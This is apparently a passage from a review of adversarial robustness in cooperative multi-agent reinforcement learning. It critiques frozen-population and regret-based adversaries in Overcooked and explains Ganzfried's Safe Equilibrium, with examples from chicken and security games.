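Chaudhary and colleagues argue that the frozen model prevents sabotage by design, but give no proof. Whether it does depends on what the original population did and on how the model combines those behaviours. The frozen model also limits what the adversary can test. If every cook in the population moves clockwise, the model is unlikely to produce the anticlockwise cook that defeated the self-play victim in Cramped Room.

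GOAT's estimate of regret can also be too low, because it uses the partner's score with a copy of itself as the best possible score. For example, a cook that only fetches onions would score 0 with a copy of itself, because neither would serve the soup. If that cook were paired with a victim that fails to serve, the estimated regret would be zero, even though a better victim could serve the soup and score well.

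### An adversary that is rational most of the time

Designers who know the adversary's rewards but are unsure whether it will pursue them can assign a probability to the worst case. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) considers an opponent that best-responds to the victim with probability 1 − ε and is irrational with probability ε. Ganzfried says the irrational opponent may play arbitrarily, but his formal definition has it minimise the victim's reward. In the version most useful here, the victim best-responds to the mixture of the rational and irrational opponents.

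Such an equilibrium exists in every finite game. The proof splits each player into a self-interested half and a hostile half, making a four-player game. By Nash's theorem, that game has an equilibrium, and recombining the halves gives a safe equilibrium of the original game.

In the Safe/Risky game, where only the hostile adversary punishes, the victim should play Risky if ε is below 9/19 and Safe if it is above. Choosing ε lets the designer decide how much expected reward to give up for protection. In a security game with three targets, Ganzfried finds that a Nash equilibrium policy suits the defender up to an ε of about 0.31, and the security policy does from about 0.57. Between those values, the defender should use a policy different from both.

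A game can have more than one safe equilibrium. In chicken, Ganzfried reports that the victim's safe equilibrium policy is to swerve 90% of the time if ε is at most 0.1, and to always swerve if ε is higher. Always driving on is also a safe equilibrium policy when ε is low. In that equilibrium the self-interested driver swerves and the hostile one does not, so at ε = 0.05 the victim earns 0.45 on average by driving on and −0.05 by swerving. The designer still has to work out which equilibrium the other driver expects.

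Finding a safe equilibrium is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Ganzfried's exact method took less than a second on average for two players with 20 actions each, but almost eight minutes for three players with five actions each. His faster approximate method, based on fictitious play, computes a self-interested response and a hostile response in every round and averages them over time. A designer could imitate this in reinforcement learning by training a self-interested adversary and a hostile one, then choosing between them at random before each episode.

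Mixing the two adversaries does not necessarily make the victim robust to other rational partners. In the running game, A is a best response to any mixture of C and E with ε below 1, so a victim that always plays A can be in a safe equilibrium without ever facing D.
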